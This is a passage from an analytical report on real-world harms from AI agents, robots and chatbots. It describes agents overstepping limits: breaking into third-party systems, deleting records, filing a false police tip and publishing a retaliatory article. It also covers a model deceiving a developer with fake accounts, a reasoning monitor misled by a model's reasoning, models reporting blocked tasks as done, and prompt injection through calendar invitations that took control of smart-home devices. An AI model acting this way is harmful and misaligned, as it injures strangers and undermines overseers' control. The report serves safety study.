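Persistent rewording still worked when the researchers used an automated method to revise each request based on the model's earlier replies. The method succeeded on one of 50 requests (2%) against GPT-6-Luna alone, and on four to 15 (8–30%) when the model was inside an agent. The researchers ran this test only once, and GPT-5.5 judged the answers without a chemist checking whether they would work. The study also scored written answers, not actions. None of the experiments in this section measured forbidden tool calls in the strongest models available in December 2026,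 so how often those models act against their own refusals remains unknown.

### From forbidden data to bodily harm

Most of the forbidden actions in the tool-call experiments involved reading or sending private data, and the tools were fake or the calls weren't carried out. This setup probably raises the rates in some ways and lowers them in others. A real hospital system would require a password and reject some calls, but real users can try again for weeks, while most of these tests gave the model a single message.

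Gupta and colleagues included a tool for drafting medication plans, and some of their rules matched words such as "contraindicated", but a keyword is a poor guide to whether a plan would hurt anyone. To estimate injuries, researchers would need tools that act on doses, orders or machines, as some robot tests do, and clinicians or engineers to judge what each tool call would have caused.

The user in these experiments also asks for something plainly forbidden, so the results are most relevant to harm to third parties, such as a patient whose file someone else wants to see. They are less relevant to a case like Bowen Wan's, in which ChatGPT allegedly helped in chat, so there was no refusal that tools could have weakened. An agent with access to her pharmacy account might just have carried out the same bad plan faster.

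### Blocking the call

A developer can also reject a forbidden call before it runs. *Mind the GAP* compared runs without controls to runs in which fixed rules rejected forbidden calls and removed private data from the tools' results. Under neutral instructions, these controls reduced leaks in all six models but did not end them. The reductions ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM-4.7.

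The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with blocking as without it. The paper concludes that blocking has no detectable deterrent effect, but the experiment could hardly have detected one, because a model learned about the block only when the software rejected a call, and by then the attempt had already made the run count as unsafe. A fair test of deterrence would measure what models did after the rejection. Some stopped, some tried other tools, and some reported that they had completed the blocked task, much like the health agents that claimed actions they had never taken. The researchers did not measure how common each reaction was.

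Discouraging a model from attempting forbidden calls matters less when a rule screens them than when a person does, because a person can tire of rejecting them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts 500 forbidden calls. Training that halves the attempts leaves 250, while a rule that catches 95% of them leaves 25. Using both would leave about 12, if the rule still catches 95%.

Some models may also rely on access controls to block a harmful action instead of refusing it themselves. In one infrastructure run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt to manipulate it, and it rejected the role it was being offered. It then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The rules blocked the calls, but without them the credentials would have been exposed.

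Rules can flag calls in harmless runs and miss harmful behavior. In *Mind the GAP*, 3.8% of the harmless control runs included a call that the rules classed as forbidden. The rate was 14.2% for DeepSeek, which often fetched more data than it needed. The rules also applied to one call at a time, so they could miss a series of permitted calls that together revealed something restricted. Stopping a call also doesn't stop the model from answering. In Nawal and colleagues' study, almost two-thirds of Mistral-7B's replies were harmful when it didn't use the web tool.

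Fixed rules work best when the danger shows up in a detail that software can check, such as a drug that isn't on Utah's list or a missing approval. They are much less useful for an email tool, because the address may be valid and the user may have permission to send messages, but the text may still accuse an innocent person of a crime.

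## Agents that affected strangers: a false police tip, a published attack and system breaches

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model used the police's public form, and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms, so a rule that checked only recipients and permissions would not have stopped the tip.

Nobody at the police department that received the false tip had asked an AI system for anything. In the same year, an agent published an article attacking a volunteer who had turned down its work, and models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic entered the computers of outside organisations. The people affected were all third parties, so they could not avoid the harm by ending a conversation or ignoring an answer.

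### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and then perform them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police list open cases and collect tips. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in the form. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story on the website of the radio station 102.5 The Bone. The model wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the street in the case notice at about the right time, and added a request for the police to get in touch.

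According to 102.5 The Bone, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or sending anything "destructive". A model that has to invent a typical task for a page that collects tips will naturally think of submitting one. The model in this case then had to judge whether a made-up tip was destructive. Submitting a tip deletes nothing and costs no money, so the model may have treated it like a newsletter sign-up. Software could have blocked every form submission without relying on the model's judgement.

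The police say the tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators. There is no report that the police questioned anyone or that anyone came to harm. The department has not explained why the tip went to spam, so it's hard to know how well the filter would work next time. If the filter reacted to something incidental, such as a missing phone number, a slightly more complete tip might have got through.

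Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The department had not noticed anything and called the delay "unacceptable". If a detective had received the tip, the police could have spent almost 12 weeks pursuing whoever matched the description, and only Anthropic could have told them that the witness did not exist.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the category that includes the tip as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. Anthropic says the known cases in this category had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe, from an alignment and security perspective, than its models' break-ins at other organisations. The Philadelphia tip did have minimal impact, but Anthropic can't take credit for that because the spam filter that stopped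 it belonged to the police. The severity ranking also depends on whose perspective is used. A false tip can bring officers to an innocent person's home, while many people whose details leak from a database never notice any effect.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Persistence doesn't explain the tip very well, because nothing was in the model's way. It better explains a separate case in the same report, in which a model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

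Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Switching off access would have prevented the tip, whereas training could only have made it less likely. But Anthropic can't switch off access in its products, because customers use agents to reach real websites.

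False tips could also do harm without accusing anyone. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the department was alarmed that automated tools might clog its backlog. A cold-case unit might receive 1,000 tips a year, 20 of them useful, and have time to follow up 200. If it can't tell which are useful, it will follow up about four of the 20. If agents add 1,000 plausible fakes, it will follow up only about two. The missed tips couldn't be traced to any single fake, and the families would never find out about them.

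### An article attacking a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Maintainers decide which outside contributions to accept. The software developer Willison (2026) recounts that in February 2026 an account called "crabby-rathbun" proposed a change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The change responded to a request that was labelled as suitable for beginners and described a possible small gain in speed.

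Shambaugh closed the proposal. Actuarial Review says he was following a policy that required human contribution. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to an article it had written accusing him of prejudice.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He wrote at least four posts about the affair, and in one he reports that an Ars Technica journalist covering the story used AI that fabricated quotes, so a second piece of machine-written text about him was published within about a week.

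There is no sign of physical injury, and Shambaugh's reputation seems to have survived. *Actuarial Review* ran a feature presenting him as a hero. But he had his own blog, an audience of programmers and a public record of the dispute. A nurse or teacher might have none of these, and an employer who searched for their name might find only the accusation.

Shambaugh argues that the case raises serious concerns about agents carrying out blackmail threats. The agent apparently published its article without first demanding anything for its silence, so the attack was closer to retaliation than to blackmail. But an agent that can research a person and publish the results has most of what it needs for blackmail.

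It is still unclear how much a human directed the agent. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. The Decoder reports that he apologised to Shambaugh and said he had neither commissioned the article nor read it before publication.

In a comment on *Malicious AI* (2026), a blog post by the security expert Schneier, a reader named Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. In the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the case's title includes the word "Allegedly".

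Feenberg's objection is a good one, because the public sequence of a rejection followed by an angry article would look the same if the operator had typed "write something about this man". The operator had an obvious reason to deny doing so, though he was anonymous and could have stayed silent. A middle possibility is that he never mentioned Shambaugh but gave the agent standing instructions to be combative or never to accept a refusal. The full instructions and a timestamped log would probably settle the matter.

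Whether the model retaliated without encouragement matters a great deal for studying how models behave, but less for judging the operator. He says he wanted an agent that worked without human intervention and that he let it publish an article about a named person without reading it first. An approval step before publication would have given him the chance to stop it.

### Words that the agent sent itself

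The tip and the article consisted entirely of words, as ChatGPT's advice to Sam Nelson and Bowen Wan did. But Nelson and Wan had opened the conversations themselves and knew that a program was answering. In the new cases, the agent selected the recipients and sent them the words, so the path to an injury would run:

output → sending → a stranger's belief → the stranger's act → injury

Both the person who reads an agent's words and the person hurt by them may be strangers. In Philadelphia, a detective would have read the tip, and someone who matched the description would have faced the consequences. Other programmers read the article attacking Shambaugh. He could at least answer it in public, but someone who became a suspect because of an anonymous tip might never see what it said.

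The protection therefore depends on the reader's scepticism, but the reader lacks the most useful fact, that a program wrote the message. The Philadelphia police say they treat tips as leads and vet them before relying on them. That policy is sensible for human tips too, but vetting usually means visiting or questioning people, which carries the same risks as a police visit prompted by an AI company's referral.

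An even clearer attempt to influence a stranger occurred when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on a cybersecurity exercise. According to Semafor, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to urge a human developer to add the code to a project, and then lied that it had made an innocent mistake. Digital Trends says the project was a real one on GitHub and calls this the most serious incident the Institute recorded.

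A developer who reviews outside contributions does so on behalf of everyone who later installs the software. The model tried to get past this review by deceiving the developer. Shambaugh was also a reviewer when the agent tried to shame him. Human review is a common remedy for agents' mistakes, but it is weaker when the agent can write to the reviewer, especially under several names.

### Break-ins during tests

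In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Fortune, 2026). According to Willison, the models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's models also breached four other organisations. Published accounts describe unauthorised access to computer systems but no injuries. The Hugging Face breach has led to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

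Later reports described OpenAI agents that worked together to break into websites in search of information. Сизов says that some of the sites belonged to the Australian government, but doesn't describe what data the agents reached or any consequences for the public. If a government site held health records, it would matter most whether an agent had changed them or only read them, because a changed record could lead a doctor to give the wrong treatment, a more serious harm than the loss of privacy from reading it.

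Fuller information is available about Anthropic's break-ins. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and the instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The consequences varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
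- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

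The customers of the company in the first incident had even less connection to the test than the company did. They had given their details to a business that had nothing to do with Anthropic, and a model copied the data because of a coincidence of names.

In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same results one at a time, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise them as real.

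Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on. The experiments support that conclusion better for Mythos 5 than for Opus 4.7, which knew its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A clear statement of which systems were in scope, which the instructions lacked, might therefore have prevented that incident. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

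The biased reasoning also misled one of the safeguards, a monitor Anthropic tested that reads a model's reasoning after a run. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Medical agents' explanations had similarly misled Ghafouri's judges. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. They also protect strangers better, because a monitor that runs afterwards can detect a deletion but can't prevent it.

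In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these numbers because the newer models always wrote first that they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

### How often agents affect outsiders

The UK Institute had deliberately given models internet access in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Digital Trends counts 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts are compatible because one run can include several actions.

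Anthropic's own searches produced far lower rates:

| What the search or test covered | Runs | Runs that affected outsiders | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Institute's tests of Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first scan | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider scan | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

None of these figures is the rate for an ordinary user's agent. The Institute had asked the model to break into a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off and with internet access. Anthropic's wider scan included a vast number of transcripts in which the model could not have reached a stranger. Only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for a second review. Among those, the rate would be about one in 1.3 million. Claude did that review, and the last row counts only break-ins or events at least as severe.

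The best available figures for agents in everyday use still come from Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, of which 73% had a human involved and 0.8% were irreversible. About 270,000 calls therefore had no sign of a human, but the two percentages don't show how many of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls were among them. If human involvement were unrelated to reversibility, about 2,200 calls, or one in 460, would have been both irreversible and unsupervised. The true number could be close to zero if people mostly supervise the risky calls, or close to 8,000 if they mostly don't. This is the figure that matters most to strangers, and Anthropic could probably calculate it from its data.

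Most of those calls were also harmless. Sending a customer a correct delivery date, for example, is irreversible. The sample doesn't show how many messages were false or unwanted.

Each of the break-ins happened during a run of about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human taking a turn. In normal use, Claude Code's typical stretch of work lasts less than a minute. An agent that runs for a day has far more time to do something harmful, and its owner has probably stopped watching.

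Of these incidents, only the attack on Shambaugh came from an agent that a member of the public was running. Ordinary use may be safer than testing, where developers switch off safeguards and set tasks that invite attacks. But incidents in testing are also easier to find, because developers keep transcripts and can search millions of them. Nobody searches an anonymous hobbyist's logs, and Shambaugh's case became public because the agent posted a link to its own article.

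### Why the counts are probably too low

Philadelphia's police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing what it was. Other people who receive a machine-written complaint, review or accusation are also unlikely to recognize it as machine-written, so most counts of these incidents depend on AI companies finding them and choosing to report them.

Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, although the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in January. Its first scan missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found the gap, and then the fourth break-in, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator that is investigating the incidents. Outside scrutiny therefore helped uncover a case before METR had published anything.

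The false tip came to light nearly three weeks after Anthropic published the results of its wider scan. Either the scan did not include that transcript or the tip didn't count as severe enough. A search for break-ins can easily miss a false statement on a public form, because sending one requires no break-in.

Anthropic has withheld the names of most of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check whether the impact really was minimal. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, according to Fortune. Counts like these can rise because agents are behaving worse or because companies are looking harder for problems, and both probably happened to some extent in 2026.

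### Bodily injury

No bodily injury is on record from any of these incidents, though Shambaugh may well have found his experience distressing. The documented harm consists of stolen and deleted data, an attack on one man's reputation, attempts to deceive a developer, and the time the affected people and organisations spent dealing with the incidents.

The lack of injuries is encouraging, but the record is short. The tip, the article, the five organisations that OpenAI's models entered in July, Anthropic's four break-ins and the UK Institute's 19 unauthorised actions add up to 30 events. By the 3/*n* rule that applied to Utah's prescription renewals, 30 events without an injury are compatible with an injury rate as high as one in ten. The events were not a random sample, and an injury that followed weeks later from a false record might never have been traced to an agent.

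Where the agents ended up also depended partly on chance. Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records because the company's name resembled a fictional one. If the name had belonged to a clinic, the deleted records might have included patients' allergies.

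## Language models that control robots and home devices

When a language model controls a robot arm, its output can injure someone without another person deciding anything. If an agent instead deleted a patient's allergies from a clinic's records, a doctor would still have to prescribe a drug the patient was allergic to before the patient was hurt.

### From a sentence to a movement

Suppose someone in a kitchen tells a robot to move a knife because they need the cutting board, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. The request passes through several layers of software and hardware before anything moves:

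| Layer | What it does | Can it tell that a toy box is a bad place for a knife? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | Interprets the words and camera images, and chooses the steps | Yes, if it considers the question |
| Permitted commands | Accept only listed operations, such as "pick" and "place" | Only if someone wrote a rule about it |
| Action model | Turns each step into movements | Perhaps |
| Motor controller | Drives the joints and avoids collisions | No |
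| Force and speed limits | Cap how hard and how fast the robot moves | No |
| Emergency stop | Halts the robot | No, but a person who presses the button can |

In some experiments, one model both plans and controls the robot's movements. Google DeepMind divides these tasks between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one model that plans and talks to people, and another that converts words and images into motor control. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends adding lower-level safety-critical controllers, made for the particular robot, to prevent collisions and regulate force.

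*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues for enforcing permissions, protective stops and limits on force and speed below the model, so that safety never depends on the model's judgement alone. These measures protect well against a robot hitting someone hard, but a robot can lower a knife into a toy box slowly and gently enough to stay within any limit on force or speed. Only the layers that deal with the meaning of an action could prevent that.

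### Four chatbots and a mobility aid

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested whether four chatbots available in December 2023 would approve harmful jobs for a robot working among people (*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, 2024). They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms, would get accurate descriptions of what the cameras saw, and could speak to people in person or by phone. They then listed jobs and asked the chatbot to rate the difficulty of each, from "feasible and easy" to "conceptually impossible". In a second version of the prompt, the chatbot also had to mark each job as acceptable or unacceptable.

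The researchers mixed ordinary chores with 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and poisoning, and ran each version once per chatbot:

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks marked acceptable | Harmful tasks marked feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

All four accepted an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid, so this must have been Copilot's one failure in the first column. Someone who loses a wheelchair or walker may be stranded or fall. Nothing in the instruction showed that the owner had agreed. A careful assistant would have asked, since moving a walker out of the way is sometimes helpful.

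The chatbots were better at rejecting a crime when the prompt named it. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted a job that involved photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

The second column of the table is weak evidence of danger. A robot with arms may be able to steal a wallet, so "feasible" can be a correct answer and doesn't mean that the model would rate the theft as acceptable. The researchers count that answer as a failure because they wanted the model to stop harmful tasks by any means. They also call a model unsafe if it fails even once, as engineers would ground a new aircraft after a critical part failed in an early test. That rule is reasonable for deciding whether to deploy a robot, but it can't measure how often the robot would hurt someone.

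A more serious objection is that the chatbots only filled in a table, approving plans in text without executing them. A model might behave more carefully when it has to issue the commands.

### From approving to doing

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* with seven much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, using five instructions for a two-armed robot. One was to "stab the thing that's not the bread", with a knife, a loaf and a baby doll on the table. The other four sounded like chores but were dangerous because of the objects involved, such as putting a can on a burner when it held compressed air.

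The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for step-by-step instructions in text, and 19% when they controlled a simulated robot's grippers using camera images. Six of the models then controlled a real robot's grippers and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every text request but never refused on the real robot.

The text requests named the objects, while the robot's cameras only showed them, so the models might have failed to recognise the danger. The researchers tested this by giving the simulated robot's controller the same list of objects, but the refusal rate stayed at 18%. The models had refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples when they were told in text that they controlled a robot and were asked for a plan, but they never refused it when they had the list and actually controlled the simulated robot.

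The transcripts from the real robot show several kinds of failure. The two GPT "Sol" models in those trials sometimes described the doll as a bag. In 21 of 22 trials with gripper control, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on two cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed, and in 18 of those 21 it still tried to pour them together. Models also rarely reconsidered once they had started, with only 12 of the 214 refusals coming partway through a task.

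The exact percentages matter less than the size of the drop in refusals, because stabbing a doll hurts nobody and each task had only one wording. Researchers found a similar drop when they gave chat models software tools. Azeem and colleagues' text test could therefore have made the models look safer than they would have been when controlling a robot.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found the same drop in some models but not in others. The study covered 11 household and laboratory tasks, including the knife and the toy box, in six versions ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. The instructions were harmless in themselves, but the model's input always revealed the hazard. If the model declined, the operator pressed it to comply up to three times.

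| Model | Dangerous action, in chat | Dangerous action, simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

These three are open-weight models. Three closed models showed no measurable increase. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every version, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

That is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' results, because both studies included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The hazards in *SayDo* may have been easier to spot, since the clue was often a label or a laboratory record, whereas Sun and colleagues' models had to infer what heat does to a pressurised can. But the same models could infer this in text. Models in *SayDo* could also call "pick", "place" or "say", while Sun and colleagues' models usually had to position the grippers themselves, which may have left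 less attention for the consequences.

In 73% of the dangerous episodes in *SayDo*, the model had flagged the hazard before going ahead, so better hazard recognition alone would not have prevented most of them. Models also gave way to the operator about twice as often when they controlled a robot as in chat. The safest models sometimes declined tasks that involved no hazard, or stopped to ask about them.

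### Scenarios from hospital records

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark mostly measures whether models recognize undesirable situations. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, along with a method for generating "constitutions", or sets of rules for robots, from examples of such situations.

The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), is based on reports from about 100 US hospitals with emergency departments. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A language model turned such reports into 319 short scenarios, each with an action that a robot might take, such as telling the grandmother. Five people answered questions about each scenario to establish the correct answers, and the researchers dropped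 scenarios where their answers differed too much.

In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. The best models scored 74% when they had to judge how an action would affect the danger. Accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude and 40 for GPT-5 when the models watched videos instead of reading text. In a separate test with images, models had to point to objects that a robot could handle within its limits, such as a maximum weight. Even the best model broke the limits 38.6% of the time.

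Newer models do better at physical safety. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's robotics models beat Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks by 6% in text and 10% in video. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the next version outperformed ER 1.6 and other leading models at following physical safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

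Hospital records are a good source of rare household accidents that a programmer might never think of. They are less useful for accidents that only a robot could cause, because very few people have yet gone to hospital with such injuries. Models in *SayDo* also named hazards and then went ahead, so a high score for naming hazards is limited reassurance. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind introduced in July, comes closer to measuring how models act. According to Parada, it tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

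### Stopping in time

A correct decision can still come too late. ER 2 can find important moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 48 centimetres in that time. In the *Tripwire* (2026) experiments, a tool call by Claude Opus 5.5 took about five seconds.

*Tripwire* describes a way around this delay. The model writes a condition in advance, called a tripwire, such as a person appearing at the gripper, and faster software interrupts the robot when the condition is met. Across 168 test scenes with a person in the way, one robot controller touched the person in 86 scenes when working alone, 66 with an ordinary agent supervising it, and 32 with an agent that wrote tripwires. With tripwires, 71 scenes ended with neither contact nor a finished task, compared with 45 when no person was present.

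Contact still occurred in 32 of 168 scenes, almost one in five, so force limits would have to make those touches harmless. Google DeepMind doesn't present its models as a substitute for such limits. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model documentation *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells customers not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. Those instructions protect people only if customers follow them, and bystanders can't know whether they have.

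Stopping safely is also harder for a robot with legs. An arm bolted to a table can stop in place, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when someone approaches. That position is lower and probably much more stable.

### Hidden instructions in a home

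Strangers can reach home devices through messages read by the AI assistant that controls them. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that instructions hidden in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document could take control of Google's Gemini assistant. When the user asked an ordinary question about their messages or appointments, Gemini read the hidden text and treated it as a command. In the demonstrations, it switched on a boiler, turned off lights and opened windows.

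The researchers attacked only their own accounts, so nobody else was at risk. They rated the boiler and the lights as moderate threats to safety, and the windows as a severe threat because a burglar could get in. Turning off the lights could cause someone on the stairs to fall, including a visitor who has never used Gemini.

Before this research, Google had already blocked Gemini from performing some actions on locks, doors and gates, according to a Google help page quoted by Willison (2024) in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*. Such a block works even when a message has misled the model, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But the list of blocked devices has to include every device that could do harm, and a burglar could enter the researchers' home through an open window as well as an open door.

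Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google responded by adding more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and software that scans for hidden instructions. The confirmations are probably a good approval step here, because someone who has asked about tomorrow's meetings will be surprised by a request to approve opening the windows. They would work less well for someone who often adjusts the heating through Gemini and has got used to agreeing.

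The researchers estimated that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* calls these attacks "exceedingly rare" but hard to defend against.

### Injuries so far

There appears to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a robot or home device injuring someone while a language model was controlling it.

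At a family event in China, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach, according to *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (Herda, 2026). In a separate incident in China in September, a humanoid lashed out at an engineer during tests, according to *Гуманоидный робот атаковал инженера во время испытаний в Китае* (Москва 24, 2026). Nobody seems to have shown that a language model chose either movement. Parada notes that most robots still follow programmed routines or a remote operator, and either could produce a kick.

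Accidents with conventional factory robots and self-driving systems should be counted separately for the same reason. A factory arm that crushes a worker while repeating a fixed movement has not misunderstood an instruction. Better guards and sensors might prevent that accident, but they wouldn't stop a robot from misunderstanding an instruction and putting a knife in a toy box.

The lack of known injuries is only weak evidence of safety. Language models still control few robots around the public, and nobody publishes how many hours those robots spend near people, so no one can calculate an injury rate. Investigators could also miss a model's role. A video of a robot's kick looks the same whether the command came from a language model, a fixed routine or a person with a remote control. To tell these apart, investigators would need a log that links the instruction and the model's plan to the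 commands that reached the motors.

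## How the law treats a chatbot's words and an agent's acts

If a language model makes a robot injure someone, the victim can draw on long-established law about dangerous machines. Families suing over a chatbot's words have had to argue first that a chatbot is a product and that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect its replies. American courts have only partly answered these questions, because the leading case ended in a settlement and most of the others are at an early stage.

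### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier model. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling is not evidence about what caused Sewell's death.

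The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim. Conway accepted that a company can defend its users' right to receive speech. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that it was. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining what made them alike. Conway also cited an opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Barrett asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model.

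On the second issue, courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and they have rejected product claims over video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. Conway separated the app from the ideas expressed in it. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product, after a plaintiff claimed it had distracted the driver who hit him. Garcia could therefore sue over the app's missing age checks, its lack of a way to report problems and its imitation of human mannerisms, but not over the ideas in the conversations. This distinction is easy to apply to an age check but much harder to apply to mannerisms, because a chatbot's stutters and "uhms" are part of what it writes.

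Conway left open whether the output was speech, whether the app was defective and whether it caused the death. No court will decide those questions in *Garcia*, because the parties told the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026) on 7 January that they had settled, and it closed the case. No appeal court had reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges.

Character Technologies has since gone bankrupt, as *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in October. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes plans to auction its models, training data and users' private conversations on 1 December. Anyone with a new claim against the company may find little money left. This makes it more important that Conway's ruling also let Garcia pursue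 Google, both as the maker of a component and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies.

### Rulings since Garcia

The clearest later ruling on a chatbot's words came in a defamation suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who says that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge let the suit proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary precedents. Defamation law already covers harmful words, so Starbuck did not need to show that Bard was a product.

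His case also shows that both sides face an awkward choice. A plaintiff who says that a chatbot's output isn't speech will struggle to sue over it as a defamatory statement. The law professor Eric Goldman notes a similar problem for companies in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. The *Garcia* defendants relied on users' right to receive speech and avoided calling themselves publishers, a label that could have hurt them in a defamation case. In doing so, they gave up some of their best free-speech arguments.

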